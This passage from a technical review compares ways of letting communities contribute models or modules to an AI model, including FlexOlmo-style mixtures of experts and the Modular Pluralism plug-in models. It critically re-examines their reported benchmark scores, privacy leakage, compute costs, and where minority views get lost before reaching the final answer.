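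CuMA also did fairly well on profiles absent from its training, with 48.1% accuracy. It has learned to send unfamiliar groups to adapters that serve similar ones, which helps if the groups really are alike but otherwise stereotypes people.

A more basic problem for a community that wants to contribute a model is that no CuMA adapter belongs to any group. One team trained all eight together on pooled data, so no group can inspect, update or withdraw its own. CuMA also needs to know who the user is, which many people would rather not tell an assistant.

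### FlexOlmo: one model, many owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model whose parts do have separate owners. It builds on the *mixture of experts*, a common architecture for large models. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks side by side, and a router picks a few for each token. Developers normally train all of them together, on pooled data. FlexOlmo's owners train theirs apart:

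1. Every owner receives the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and has learned from a trillion tokens of web text.
2. The owner adds a copy of each feed-forward network and trains only the copies on private text. The public networks and the attention parts stay frozen.
3. The owner also trains a *router embedding*, a vector that represents the kind of text the new module handles. It starts as the average of the vectors for a sample of the owner's documents.
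4. The operator collects the modules and stacks their router embeddings into one matrix. Multiplying a token's vector by this matrix gives every module a score, and the highest-scoring modules process the token.

Every owner trains a module alongside the same frozen public network, so the modules learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. A version without this anchoring scored 38.8 on average, against 46.7 for the complete recipe. Because the owners never compare their modules directly, the router also subtracts a small amount from each private module's routing score, which must then exceed the public module's score by a margin. In an optional last step, the operator tunes the router on public documents that resemble each owner's private ones, which raised the average to 47.8.

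Shi and colleagues used seven collections to stand in for the private owners' data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, maths and Reddit. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for any one token.

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the model trained only on public data, but the averages in its results give smaller gains. With the public module and three private ones, the average score rose from 36.9 to 47.8, or 30%. With all seven private modules, it rose from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%.

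FlexOlmo's reported 10.1% gain over earlier merging methods is measured against the best of them, Branch-Train-Merge, which runs the specialised models separately and averages their output probabilities. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and Branch-Train-Merge 43.4. Most of that lead comes from maths, where they scored 50.7 and 21.2. Without maths, the averages would be 47.4 and 46.5. In the larger test, FlexOlmo would still lead by 52.8 to 50.0 without maths, a wider margin.

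Keeping the data apart reduced performance surprisingly little. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

To remove a module, the operator deletes its networks and its row of the router matrix. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Deletion removes everything learned from the owner's data unless the router has been tuned jointly. After that optional tuning, the router's other rows still slightly reflect the owner's data, because it determined which public documents the operator used. Whether a community can make an operator delete its module depends on who controls the model, not on the architecture.

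The experiments tested skills and knowledge, not values. Some of FlexOlmo's modules were trained on news and Reddit, like the political models in *Modular Pluralism*, but nobody tested whether FlexOlmo's modules preserve the writers' outlook. The router also chooses modules by the kind of text, and a question about abortion looks much the same whichever community's answer the user wants. CuMA's results suggest that the router would also need information about the desired perspective.

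Small groups would also struggle with the scale of training. Each simulated owner trained on 50 billion tokens. At the speed of the original public run, that would take one high-end H100 processor about 77 days, not counting the extra networks. Few communities have that much text, and even fewer have the hardware.

### Can the modules be smaller?

*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six of FlexOlmo's private modules into adapters. It subtracted the public weights from each module's weights, then used singular value decomposition to approximate the difference with a pair of thin matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, determines how much detail they keep. The compressed model scored 47.18 on average, compared with 45.46 for the full-sized version, and had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion.

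The improvement may be partly luck, because the researchers chose the ranks by performance on benchmarks that also count towards the score. The average also leaves out the separate maths and code benchmarks, where FlexOlmo had made large gains. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than knowledge tasks, and the maths module lost accuracy when compressed.

Still, a much smaller module appears to be enough for many purposes. This doesn't yet make training cheaper, because Pirchert and colleagues started from modules already trained at full size. They say owners could train small modules from the start, which is what communities would need.

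### When separate parts do not fit together

Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, found that FlexOlmo's routing is suboptimal when they applied it to models that answer questions about images. They trace the problem to owners working in isolation, which leaves the router's scores for different modules on different scales. The modules' outputs differ in size too. Let h_pub be the public module's output, Δ_m the difference between private module m's output and h_pub, and α_m the weight the router gives module m. The combined output is then

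o = h_pub + Σ α_m Δ_m.

Suppose the router gives two modules a weight of 0.3 each, but one module's output differs from the public output by 1 and the other's by 5. Their effects are 0.3 and 1.5, so the community whose training happened to produce the larger change would have five times the influence despite the equal weights.

DistMoE adds a second round of training. Each owner uses only its own data and some public data to adjust a small extra layer, which brings the module's differences to a common scale, and to recalibrate the router. With a model based on Phi-2.7B, the score on a test for imagined objects rose from 75.0 to 80.5. Other gains were often smaller. With a model based on Qwen-1.8B, the gains on question-answering tests were about a point or less.

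The same experiments show that removing a module can have side effects. Removing the module trained on GQA, a set of questions about pictures, lowered the GQA score from 55.4 to 43.4. It also lowered the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, from 42.7 to 34.8. Removing TextVQA's own module raised the TextVQA score to 45.2. An operator who removes one community's module should therefore test how the others perform without it.

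Post-training makes it even harder to keep modules separate. FlexOlmo's public model had learned only to continue text, while an assistant must also follow instructions. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the shared parts significantly hurt performance when the modules had to learn new behaviour. Their method, BAR, lets each module's training change some or all of the shared parts, then averages the resulting versions.

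BAR scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a single model retrained on everything, but its chat score fell to 38.7 from the original model's 48.9. BAR's router also needs a sample of training data from every domain, about 5% of the instruction data in the experiments, so owners would have to share some of their texts. Because the shared parts are an average, they still reflect a module after it is deleted, and the operator would have to average again without it and retrain the router.

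### What the owner still gives away

A module can reveal some of its training texts even if they never leave the owner's computers. Shi and colleagues tried to recover training documents from FlexOlmo's maths module by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and sampling ten continuations per document. They recovered 0.7% of the documents nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on the collection. For private or sensitive texts, they recommend training with differential privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single document.

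The router embedding also reveals information about the private documents. Jiang and colleagues point out that it is an average over them, so anyone who receives it learns roughly what those documents are about. FlexOlmo's data owners adjust the embedding during training, which obscures this information somewhat. MetaMoE mixes public documents into the average. With N private and m public documents, the private ones make up N/(N + m) of it. Jiang and colleagues argue that an outsider who doesn't know N cannot recover the private part.

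This gives a large archive little protection. With 10,000 private documents and the 500 public ones used in the experiments, 95% of the embedding still comes from private documents. Owners also disclose which public documents they chose. Because they pick documents that resemble the private ones, the list can hint at what the private ones contain, although Jiang and colleagues say it reveals nothing private. These risks matter little for a community that openly contributes texts in its own dialect, but they matter more for a support group for people with a stigmatised illness.

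### Choosing a level

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the largest side-by-side comparison, implements 26 ways of combining models but does not settle which level is best for communities. Methods that combine weights averaged 60.1, against 53.5 for all methods. But weight-combining methods usually need models with the same architecture, and one of the two test pools mixed Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the averages may not cover the same cases. Of the four methods the paper singles out as strongest, three work by exchanging text between models. The software includes two datasets on cultural diversity, but the main comparison used neither.

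The choice of method also affects how long a contribution remains usable. A model that writes advice can work with the next assistant, and so can a proxy-tuning pair if the tokenizer stays the same. Adapters and modules fit only the model they were made for, so a community would have to train new ones whenever the operator replaced that model.

| | Written advice | Combined logits | Merged weights | Separate modules |
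|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the assistant | Ordinary API | Scores for the whole vocabulary at every step | All weights | All weights and control of the architecture |
| What the models must share | Only a language | A tokenizer | An architecture and, in practice, a starting model | The same public model |
| Running cost | Each consulted model writes a comment, and the assistant reads it | Small models run alongside the assistant at every token | Same as one model | Several modules run at every token |
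| What a person can inspect | The comments themselves | How far each token's score moved | Very little | Which modules processed each token |
| Removing a contribution | Stop consulting the model | Drop its term from the sum | Merge again without it | Delete the module and its router row, then check the other modules |

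## Do community models represent people better than simpler methods do?

An operator who wants an assistant to reflect more views can add a sentence to its prompt asking for them. Community models must outperform this prompt to justify the work of training them. Researchers have compared the two repeatedly for only one plug-in design, the written advice of *Modular Pluralism*. The first results strongly favoured community models, but several later ones did not.

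### The original tests

*Modular Pluralism* tested six assistants released in 2023 and early 2024: Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers tested each one before and after post-training. They compared the pool of six political community models with three alternatives: the assistant alone, the assistant instructed to reflect "diverse values and perspectives", and the assistant reading a comment from only one community model, which it picked from a list of descriptions.

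The test of Overton pluralism used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in a situation and explains how each one applies. For example, free speech is one of the values listed for taking down 4chan. A text-entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, compares every sentence of an answer with every explanation. A value counts as covered if the model predicts that its explanation follows from at least one sentence. *Value coverage* is the share of the listed values that an answer covers.

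Across 3,132 situations, the pool raised value coverage by an average of 68.5% in relative terms, but the starting scores were low. With Llama 2 13B, coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4%, so the answers still missed about seven in ten of the listed values. Coverage rose from 19.3% to 36.3% with the largest Llama 2 but fell from 16.8% to 15.0% with the smallest, perhaps because a weak assistant is bad at summarising six comments.

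The scores also depend heavily on which entailment model is used. ChatGPT's answers with the pool scored 29.0% under the first entailment model and 54.9% under a second, though the pool scored higher than the alternatives with both. Human annotators also preferred the pool. When five of them compared 100 pairs of answers, its win rate was 45.8% higher than that of the instructed assistant, the strongest alternative. With GPT-4 as the judge, the margin was 16.5%.

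The other main results are below, all for post-trained assistants.

| Test | Assistant | Alone | With an instruction | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements, three options | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Value judgements, three options | Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| Value judgements, two options | ChatGPT | 84.0% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Value judgements, two options | Llama 2 13B | 34.3% | 39.9% | 71.2% |
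| OpinionQA | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| OpinionQA | Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| GlobalOpinionQA (distance, lower is better) | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (distance, lower is better) | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |

The first two tests concern steerable pluralism. In the value judgements, the assistant has to say whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The two-option version leaves out the "either" cases. Llama 2 made large gains, but it started below the 50% that random guessing would score on the two-option version, so the pool was partly making up for the model's inability to do the task. ChatGPT could do the task, and the pool helped it more than an instruction did on the ambiguous cases but made almost no further difference on the clear-cut ones.

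OpinionQA is a set of American survey questions. The assistant is scored on whether its most likely answer matches the most common answer in a group defined by party, religion, income or another trait. ChatGPT scored 53.1% alone and 56.4% with the pool of community models. The gain looks modest, and it is harder to interpret because the prompt for ChatGPT alone did not name the group, whereas the other prompts in the table did. ChatGPT alone presumably came this close because many groups share the same most common answer. Naming the group without adding the pool made ChatGPT worse.

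GlobalOpinionQA tests distributional pluralism by comparing the assistant's answer probabilities with survey results from a given country. The pool of community models reduced the distance between the two by 14.9% on average. On a second test, MoralChoice, the reduction was 16.1%, but the researchers set the target themselves instead of taking it from a survey. They chose certainty for easy moral questions and 50–50 for hard ones.

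### When hesitation looks like representation

Both distribution tests use the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. For two distributions p and q, let m be their average, (p + q)/2. The distance is

√( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) ),

where each sum runs over the answer options. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it. An assistant that is certain of "support" picks the majority answer and would pass a test like OpinionQA, but its distance from the survey is 0.49. An assistant that gives each answer 50% has a distance of 0.09. Even an assistant that picks the wrong majority, giving "support" 40%, is closer to the survey than the first, with a distance of 0.17.

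Averaging over six comments could therefore shorten the distance just by making an overconfident assistant less certain. This probably explains part of ChatGPT's improvement. With the pool, its distance was 0.316, not far below the 0.335 that the version from before post-training reached with an instruction and no pool. But reduced confidence can't explain all of the pool's effect. Adding the pool to that earlier version cut its distance from 0.360 to 0.274, and on OpinionQA the pool had left that version's uncertainty almost unchanged.

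The survey experiments of Suh and colleagues show the same conflict between measures, though they used a different distance. On questions about 22 American groups, the pool of community models named the wrong top answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a simple prompt. But the pool's distance score (lower is better) was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the group. Models tuned on surveys reached about 0.10.

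The comparison is not entirely fair to community models. According to the appendix, Suh and colleagues used the steering procedure with GPT-3.5 instead of the averaging procedure, which is meant for matching distributions. The choice is understandable, since the original system steers towards a named group this way. But one comment cannot show how opinion is divided within a group, and GPT-3.5 was likely to turn that comment into a near-certain answer.

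The poor result may be due as much to the assistant as to the pool of community models. When the same researchers prompted Llama 2 7B without community models, the post-trained version scored 0.308 and the version from before post-training scored 0.173. They did not report a score for GPT-3.5 alone, so it is unclear whether the community models made its distribution better or worse.

### Health questions

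The strongest evidence against community models comes from tests on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) collected these questions from the kinds of dataset used in the original tests, including Value Kaleidoscope and both opinion surveys. It ran the original community models with eight assistants, using a version of each from before post-training and one from after, and measured value coverage on 1,649 situations.

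Instructing the assistant to be pluralistic beat the pool in 14 of the 16 cases, and using the assistant alone beat it in 13. According to the paper's text, both beat the pool every time, but its table shows exceptions for Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT. Post-trained ChatGPT covered 26.7% of the listed values on its own, 32.2% with the instruction and 18.1% with the pool. In pairwise comparisons by people and by GPT-4, the pool no longer had a clear lead over any alternative.

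Part of the gap comes from length, because longer answers have more chances to cover a value. The pool's answers were short because the assistant was summarising. ChatGPT averaged 5.2 sentences with the pool and 11.6 with the instruction. When coverage is divided by the number of sentences, the pool beats both alternatives for six of the eight post-trained assistants. This measure favours short answers, since the most obvious values tend to come first, but it suggests that the pool's summaries had more content than the raw scores imply.

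Coverage can also reward vague answers. When the dataset's situation was donating a kidney when you have only one, the instructed assistant mentioned access to healthcare and the cultural and religious beliefs that may make donation taboo. The answer with the pool mostly recommended professional medical advice. The instructed assistant's answer includes more considerations, but a reader from a religious community would learn little from it about what her tradition teaches.

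Shetty and colleagues also tested whether the community training mattered. They took Mistral 7B, the kind of model from which the community models had been built, and had it play six roles that GPT-4o chose for each situation. The six role-played comments together covered 44.2% of the listed values, compared with 47.8% for the six community models. With ten roles, coverage reached 49.4%. On health questions, then, training on political news and Reddit achieved little that a set of prompts could not. (The final answers covered far less than the comments in both cases, because much was lost in the summary.)

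### Generated perspectives instead of communities

Later systems keep the structure of *Modular Pluralism* but generate the perspectives when a question arrives. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, EthosAgents. One model invents six people with a stake in the situation, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian. A second model writes a comment for each character, and the assistant uses these comments as it would use comments from a pool of community models.

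VISPA, by Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, starts from a list of 31 values, which range from security and tradition to karma and the African ethic of Ubuntu. An entailment model picks the six most relevant to the question, and Llama 3 8B writes one comment for each. To make a comment express a value, the software changes the model's internal state h at each token to

h + λv,

where v is a direction that separates examples of the value from counterexamples, and λ sets how hard to push. This requires open weights for the model that writes the comments, but not for the assistant.

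The table shows post-trained assistants' value coverage on the health situations. The scores for the instruction come from Shetty and colleagues because neither later paper includes them in its main comparison.

| Assistant | Alone | Instruction | Community models | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
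| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

EthosAgents scores higher than the community models with every assistant, but lower than the instruction with four of the seven. Its score with Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 25.5%. VISPA is the only one of the three systems that scores higher than the instruction with every assistant, sometimes by just two or three points. It also suits the test unusually well, because the test counts how many listed values an answer covers and VISPA builds every comment around a value from a list.

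These three health papers share authors and reuse one another's baseline scores, so they do not amount to three independent failures of community models. An independent comparison arrived in September 2026, when Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, set out to predict how a country would answer a survey question without any survey answers to learn from. Their method works as follows:

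1. A model chooses the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The software combines the traits into groups, such as Christian men of working age with a degree, and removes impossible or implausible combinations.
3. Mistral 7B invents a typical member of each group and writes several different opinions that such a person might hold.
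4. The assistant answers the question once for each opinion. The software averages its answer probabilities within each group and then across the groups.

If group i has m_i opinions, and P_ij(o) is the probability of option o after the assistant reads opinion j, the prediction for n groups is

P(o) = (1/n) Σ_i [ (1/m_i) Σ_j P_ij(o) ].

This version gives every group the same weight. The average question involves 32 groups and 88 opinions. For a Belgian question about Germany's influence in the European Union, the group of Christian men with a degree produced one opinion that Germany has too much influence and another that it has about the right amount, whereas a community model would have contributed a single comment.

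The researchers tested the method on all 28,763 pairs of country and question in GlobalOpinionQA. The scores are Jensen–Shannon distances.

| Assistant | Direct prompt naming the country | Community models | Generated perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

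Community models beat the direct prompt with three of the four assistants, and generated perspectives beat both every time. Telling the assistant to think through several viewpoints before answering did not help. It increased the distance with three assistants and hardly changed it with the fourth.

When Wu and colleagues kept only the five opinions with the most demographic weight, the method still beat the community models by 8–21% in most settings, so its advantage does not come only from having 88 opinions instead of six comments. Variety within groups matters a great deal, however. On the questions where they could get individual survey responses, allowing only one opinion per group increased the distance from 0.211 to 0.314. Most of the advantage over the community models came from questions where no answer had a clear majority.

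Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random 57% of the questions, and one result gives reason for caution about the exact margins. With Qwen2.5 7B, the direct prompt scored 0.394, almost the same as before, but the community models improved from 0.355 to 0.308. A random selection should not change one method's score so much and the other's so little. On this smaller set, the community models beat the direct prompt with all four assistants and still lost to the generated perspectives.

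The smaller set also allowed a comparison with models tuned on survey answers to other questions. Mistral 7B tuned this way scored 0.217, the best result of all, but Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.539, the worst. Suh and colleagues had found survey tuning reliable across four models, but the method may need to be adjusted for each model.

Generated perspectives are a strong alternative to community models for predicting survey responses, but they give a community no part in the process. The invented people's views all come from a general model and may repeat its stereotypes. Wu and colleagues warn that their step for removing implausible groups could exclude real minorities.

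### Why the results disagree

The community models' training texts may explain the health results, since political news and Reddit posts contain little about how different traditions regard organ donation. The original OpinionQA scores offer some support for this. With ChatGPT, the pool scored 5.5 points higher than the best other method in the table for groups defined by political party, which its training texts suited, but only 1.3 points higher for religious groups. However, it also gained 5.5 points for groups defined by sex, even though no community model represented men or women.

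Topic cannot be the whole explanation, because community models did well on other health questions. In Wu and colleagues' separate results for the survey questions in the health benchmark, the pool beat the direct prompt with all four assistants. Shetty and colleagues also found that the pool performed relatively better on distributions than on coverage or steering. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the topic. Even bland comments can reduce the assistant's overconfidence when it averages its answers over six of them, but when it summarises the comments, bland ones displace what it would have written by itself.

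Stronger assistants might also need less help. Shetty and colleagues say the simple instruction succeeded because the models have steadily improved, and trained advisors likewise added less to a stronger assistant in the Kalamang translation test. But this improvement cannot explain the reversal on health, which also occurred with Llama 2 13B, one of the original assistants. The instruction raised that model's coverage from 19.4% to 33.0%, and the pool lowered it to 14.8%. Stronger assistants are also better at summarising, which helps the pool. None of the main comparisons used anything close to the assistants on sale in late 2026, so it is unknown which effect would be larger today.

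The original scores have also been hard to reproduce. Zhong and colleagues reran the community models on the original tests with Llama 2 13B.

| Test | Community models, original | Community models, rerun | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage | 29.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steering accuracy | 50.8% and 52.2% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distance from target distribution | 0.238 and 0.286 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

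Where the original column has two figures, each comes from a different dataset. The rerun used only the first 1,000 cases for steering and distributions, which may explain some of the difference in those scores, but the coverage test used almost the same situations as before. Compared with the original scores, EthosAgents and VISPA have almost no lead in coverage and fall well behind in steering.

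The three kinds of pluralism also need different evidence, and the tests provide more of it for some kinds than for others. Distributional pluralism should be tested against a good survey, as long as the survey can also show errors within groups. Wu and colleagues checked their predictions against individual responses and found a distance of 0.267 for demographic groups, compared with 0.211 for whole countries. They did not report this check for community models.

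A fair test of steering would use questions on which groups disagree and tell every method which group to answer for. For Overton pluralism, an answer should state each view in a way its holders would accept. Value coverage doesn't measure this, and the human judges in these studies only chose which answer seemed more pluralistic. A community model might represent its own members well even where its answers mention fewer values than those from a good prompt, but these tests could not have detected that.

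### Is the extra computation worth it?

Combining models does not always help, even on questions that don't involve values. In *MoCo*, a large comparison of methods for combining models, the combinations beat single models in 61.0% of settings on average.

Community models always require extra computation. *Modular Pluralism* estimates the increase at 10%, but this is just the ratio of the models' sizes, 42/405, and leaves out the comments the assistant has to read. The computation for one token grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a rough calculation can include the comments. Suppose the assistant has 405 billion weights, the question has 100 tokens, each comment has 200 and the final answer has 300.

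| Work | Tokens × weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 400 × 405 billion | 162 trillion |
| Six community models read the question and write comments | 6 × 300 × 7 billion | 12.6 trillion |
| Assistant reads the six comments | 1,200 × 405 billion | 486 trillion |

The community models add 8% to the assistant's computation, close to the published estimate, but reading their comments adds 300%, so the whole system does about four times as much computation as the assistant alone. The bill would rise by less, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the total cost goes up by about 80%.

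Averaging takes relatively more computation. On its own, the assistant reads 100 tokens and writes one letter to answer a multiple-choice question. With the pool, it reads the question six times, each time with a comment, for a total of 1,800 tokens, and the system does about 18 times as much computation. That may be acceptable for a survey researcher, who needs each answer only once.

The community models' own share also depends on the assistant's design. If the assistant were a mixture of experts that used only 40 billion weights per token, the six community models would add 79%, not counting the computation the assistant needs to read their comments.

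Generating the perspectives instead removes the need to train community models, but it doesn't shorten the running time. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the full GlobalOpinionQA run took 17.2 hours with generated perspectives and 16.6 hours with community models. On the much smaller set of health questions, generated perspectives took about three times as long as community models. An instruction to reflect diverse values adds about a dozen words to the prompt.

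## How much of a minority's view reaches the final answer?

Most comparisons between methods score only the assistant's final answer. If that answer leaves out a minority's view, nobody can tell from the score where the view was lost.

A minority view missing from the final answer may have been lost at any of four stages. Members of the community may never have written it down, at least not where the model's builders looked. The model may have failed to learn it from their texts, or may have learned it but left it out of its comment on this question. Finally, the assistant may have dropped it even though the comment included it. Later stages cannot restore a lost view unless the assistant learned it in its own training.

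### From a community to its texts

The default community models in *Modular Pluralism* were trained on news articles and Reddit, a site of topic forums. Neither source is a representative sample of a community. People who read a forum without posting contribute no text, while outsiders and former members can often post alongside current ones. Next-token training also gives more weight to people who write more. If 5% of a forum's members write half of its text, they get about half of the influence over the model. Journalists and editors, rather than readers, choose what the news covers.

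Voting can remove a minority's view altogether. Suppose 100 members split 80 to 20 on a question, and each upvotes the comments they agree with and downvotes the rest. A comment for the majority view scores +60, and one for the minority view scores −60. A collection of the forum's highest-scoring comments would then include only the majority view.

Lin and Wei (2026) faced this problem in *CommunityBench*, a test of 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. They kept only posts with at least ten comments and had GPT-4o describe each subreddit's shared values from its 50 most upvoted posts, so quiet and outvoted members had little chance of shaping the description. Reddit gives researchers only a comment's net score, so +5 could mean 10 votes up and 5 down, or 100 up and 95 down. Lin and Wei estimated each comment's upvotes and downvotes from the share of upvotes on the whole post, then used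 the estimated upvotes to measure how much of the community preferred each comment. In the example above, good estimates would recover the 80–20 split, but only among people who voted.

### From texts to a model

Lin and Wei gave 17 general models a subreddit's profile, a post and an average of four replies, and asked which reply the community would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 40.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models also struggled to predict how support was spread over the replies. The best rank correlation between the predicted and estimated orders was 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

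Yet GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time when it had to pick which community a set of replies came from. It did almost as well without being shown how the community had voted, so it was presumably recognising the topic, which is much easier than working out what the community thinks.

Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers, which is a problem for small communities. Models did better with the raw conversations than with a summary of them, which supports working from a community's own texts. Lin and Wei also fine-tuned a small model on their community data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than prompts that described each person's demographics. But they trained one model on all the communities together, so this result is not evidence for giving each community its own model. The general models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do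 better.

A broad definition of the community makes the problem worse. *Modular Pluralism* uses one model per continent in its cultural pool. Suppose that 80% of people in one country accept a custom, 20% in another do, and 90% of the texts come from the first country. A model that learns the pooled average will put acceptance at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. That is 6 percentage points too low for the first country and 54 too high for the second, and users can't see that the two countries differ.

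A model *flattens* a group when it makes the members seem more alike than they are, and *misportrays* them when it gets their views wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found both in four language models, in studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompts naming an identity can essentialise it, or treat it as if it determined what a person thinks.

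### What happens when a model has to speak for a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured how far such a prompt moves a model towards the group it names. It used 43,402 human ratings of 7,210 texts. People had rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. The researchers had 23 open models rate the same texts, first without a profile and then with instructions to answer as a member of a particular group.

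In one example, four women rated a Reddit comment that attacked male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost no probability, so its answer barely reflected the view of the woman who was most offended.

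For the full test, the researchers scored similarity as

s = 1 − d/4,

where d is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn the model's ratings into the group's. Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 models that had not been post-trained. Among the 12 post-trained models it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged.

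Despite that near-zero average, the post-trained models became less similar to Black raters when told to answer as Black raters, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one point further from the real ratings. Bigger models were no easier to steer.

The next table shows how much each group's average rating differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the profile changed the models' ratings. For a faithful model, the two amounts would be equal.

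| Rating and group | Real difference | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Intimacy, Black raters | +0.048 | −0.025 | +0.030 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

The post-trained models exaggerated how offensive Black raters found the comments, showed a difference for women that was absent from the real ratings, and shifted their ratings in the wrong direction for Asian raters. The models without post-training did not follow the real differences either. Their offensiveness ratings improved mainly because they started too high and most profiles lowered them. Models rated politeness too low, so almost any increase helped.

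Each text had only about six ratings in total, so a group's opinion of a single text rests on very few people. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested prompts rather than models trained on a group's writing. Such models might correct a stereotype that a one-line label triggers, but the light adapters in *Modular Pluralism* may leave old stereotypes in place. In steering, the assistant could also pick the most stereotypical comment.

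### From a model to a comment

Even if a model has learned a minority view, a single comment may not contain it. Suppose a community model expresses a view in 20% of its comments. *Modular Pluralism* uses one comment from each model per question, so the view would be missing four times out of five. With ten independent comments, it would appear at least once 89% of the time, but the assistant would have ten times as much to read.

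Extra comments may also add less variety than they seem to. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (June 2026), Majer, Šnajder and Tutek compared human reviews of 100 books with reviews by five language models. They split the reviews into sentences and grouped sentences that made similar points into "aspects". They then sorted the reviews of each book into five perspectives, based on the combination of aspects in each review. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models below are small versions.

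| Source of the reviews | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, writing as invented people | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 41.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1, writing as invented people | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, with more random sampling | 83.8% | 51.6% |
| Held-out human reviews | not reported | 97.6% |

Gemini prompted with invented personas raised almost every point that human reviewers raised, but combined the points in the same one or two ways. More random sampling raised its coverage of perspectives only from 28.5% to 29.1%. Rarer points also appeared less often than in human reviews, even when the overall range looked broad.

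The researchers chose a coarse grouping of five perspectives per book, and opinions on novels are not moral outlooks. None of the models had learned from a particular community. Still, the result is a warning for any system that scores its comments by the topics they mention, because six comments on assisted dying could all bring up faith, family and autonomy and reach the same conclusion.

*Modular Pluralism* gives an example about putting an injured animal out of its misery. The six community models wrote about compassion, veterinary procedure and alternative treatment. Some urged caution, but none objected that people have no right to decide when an animal dies. That objection is the most distinctive minority view in the final answer, and the assistant added it without drawing on the community models.

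### From the comments to the answer

*Modular Pluralism* used a text-entailment model, as in its tests of value coverage, to measure how much the assistant keeps. A comment counted as reflected if at least one sentence of the final answer followed from it. The assistants reflected 51.2% of the comments, or about three of the six. The share was 57.7% for comments from models trained on Reddit and 44.7% for those from models trained on news. The researchers suggest that social media contains more unusual views, which may stand out. They found no significant bias against left, centre or right.

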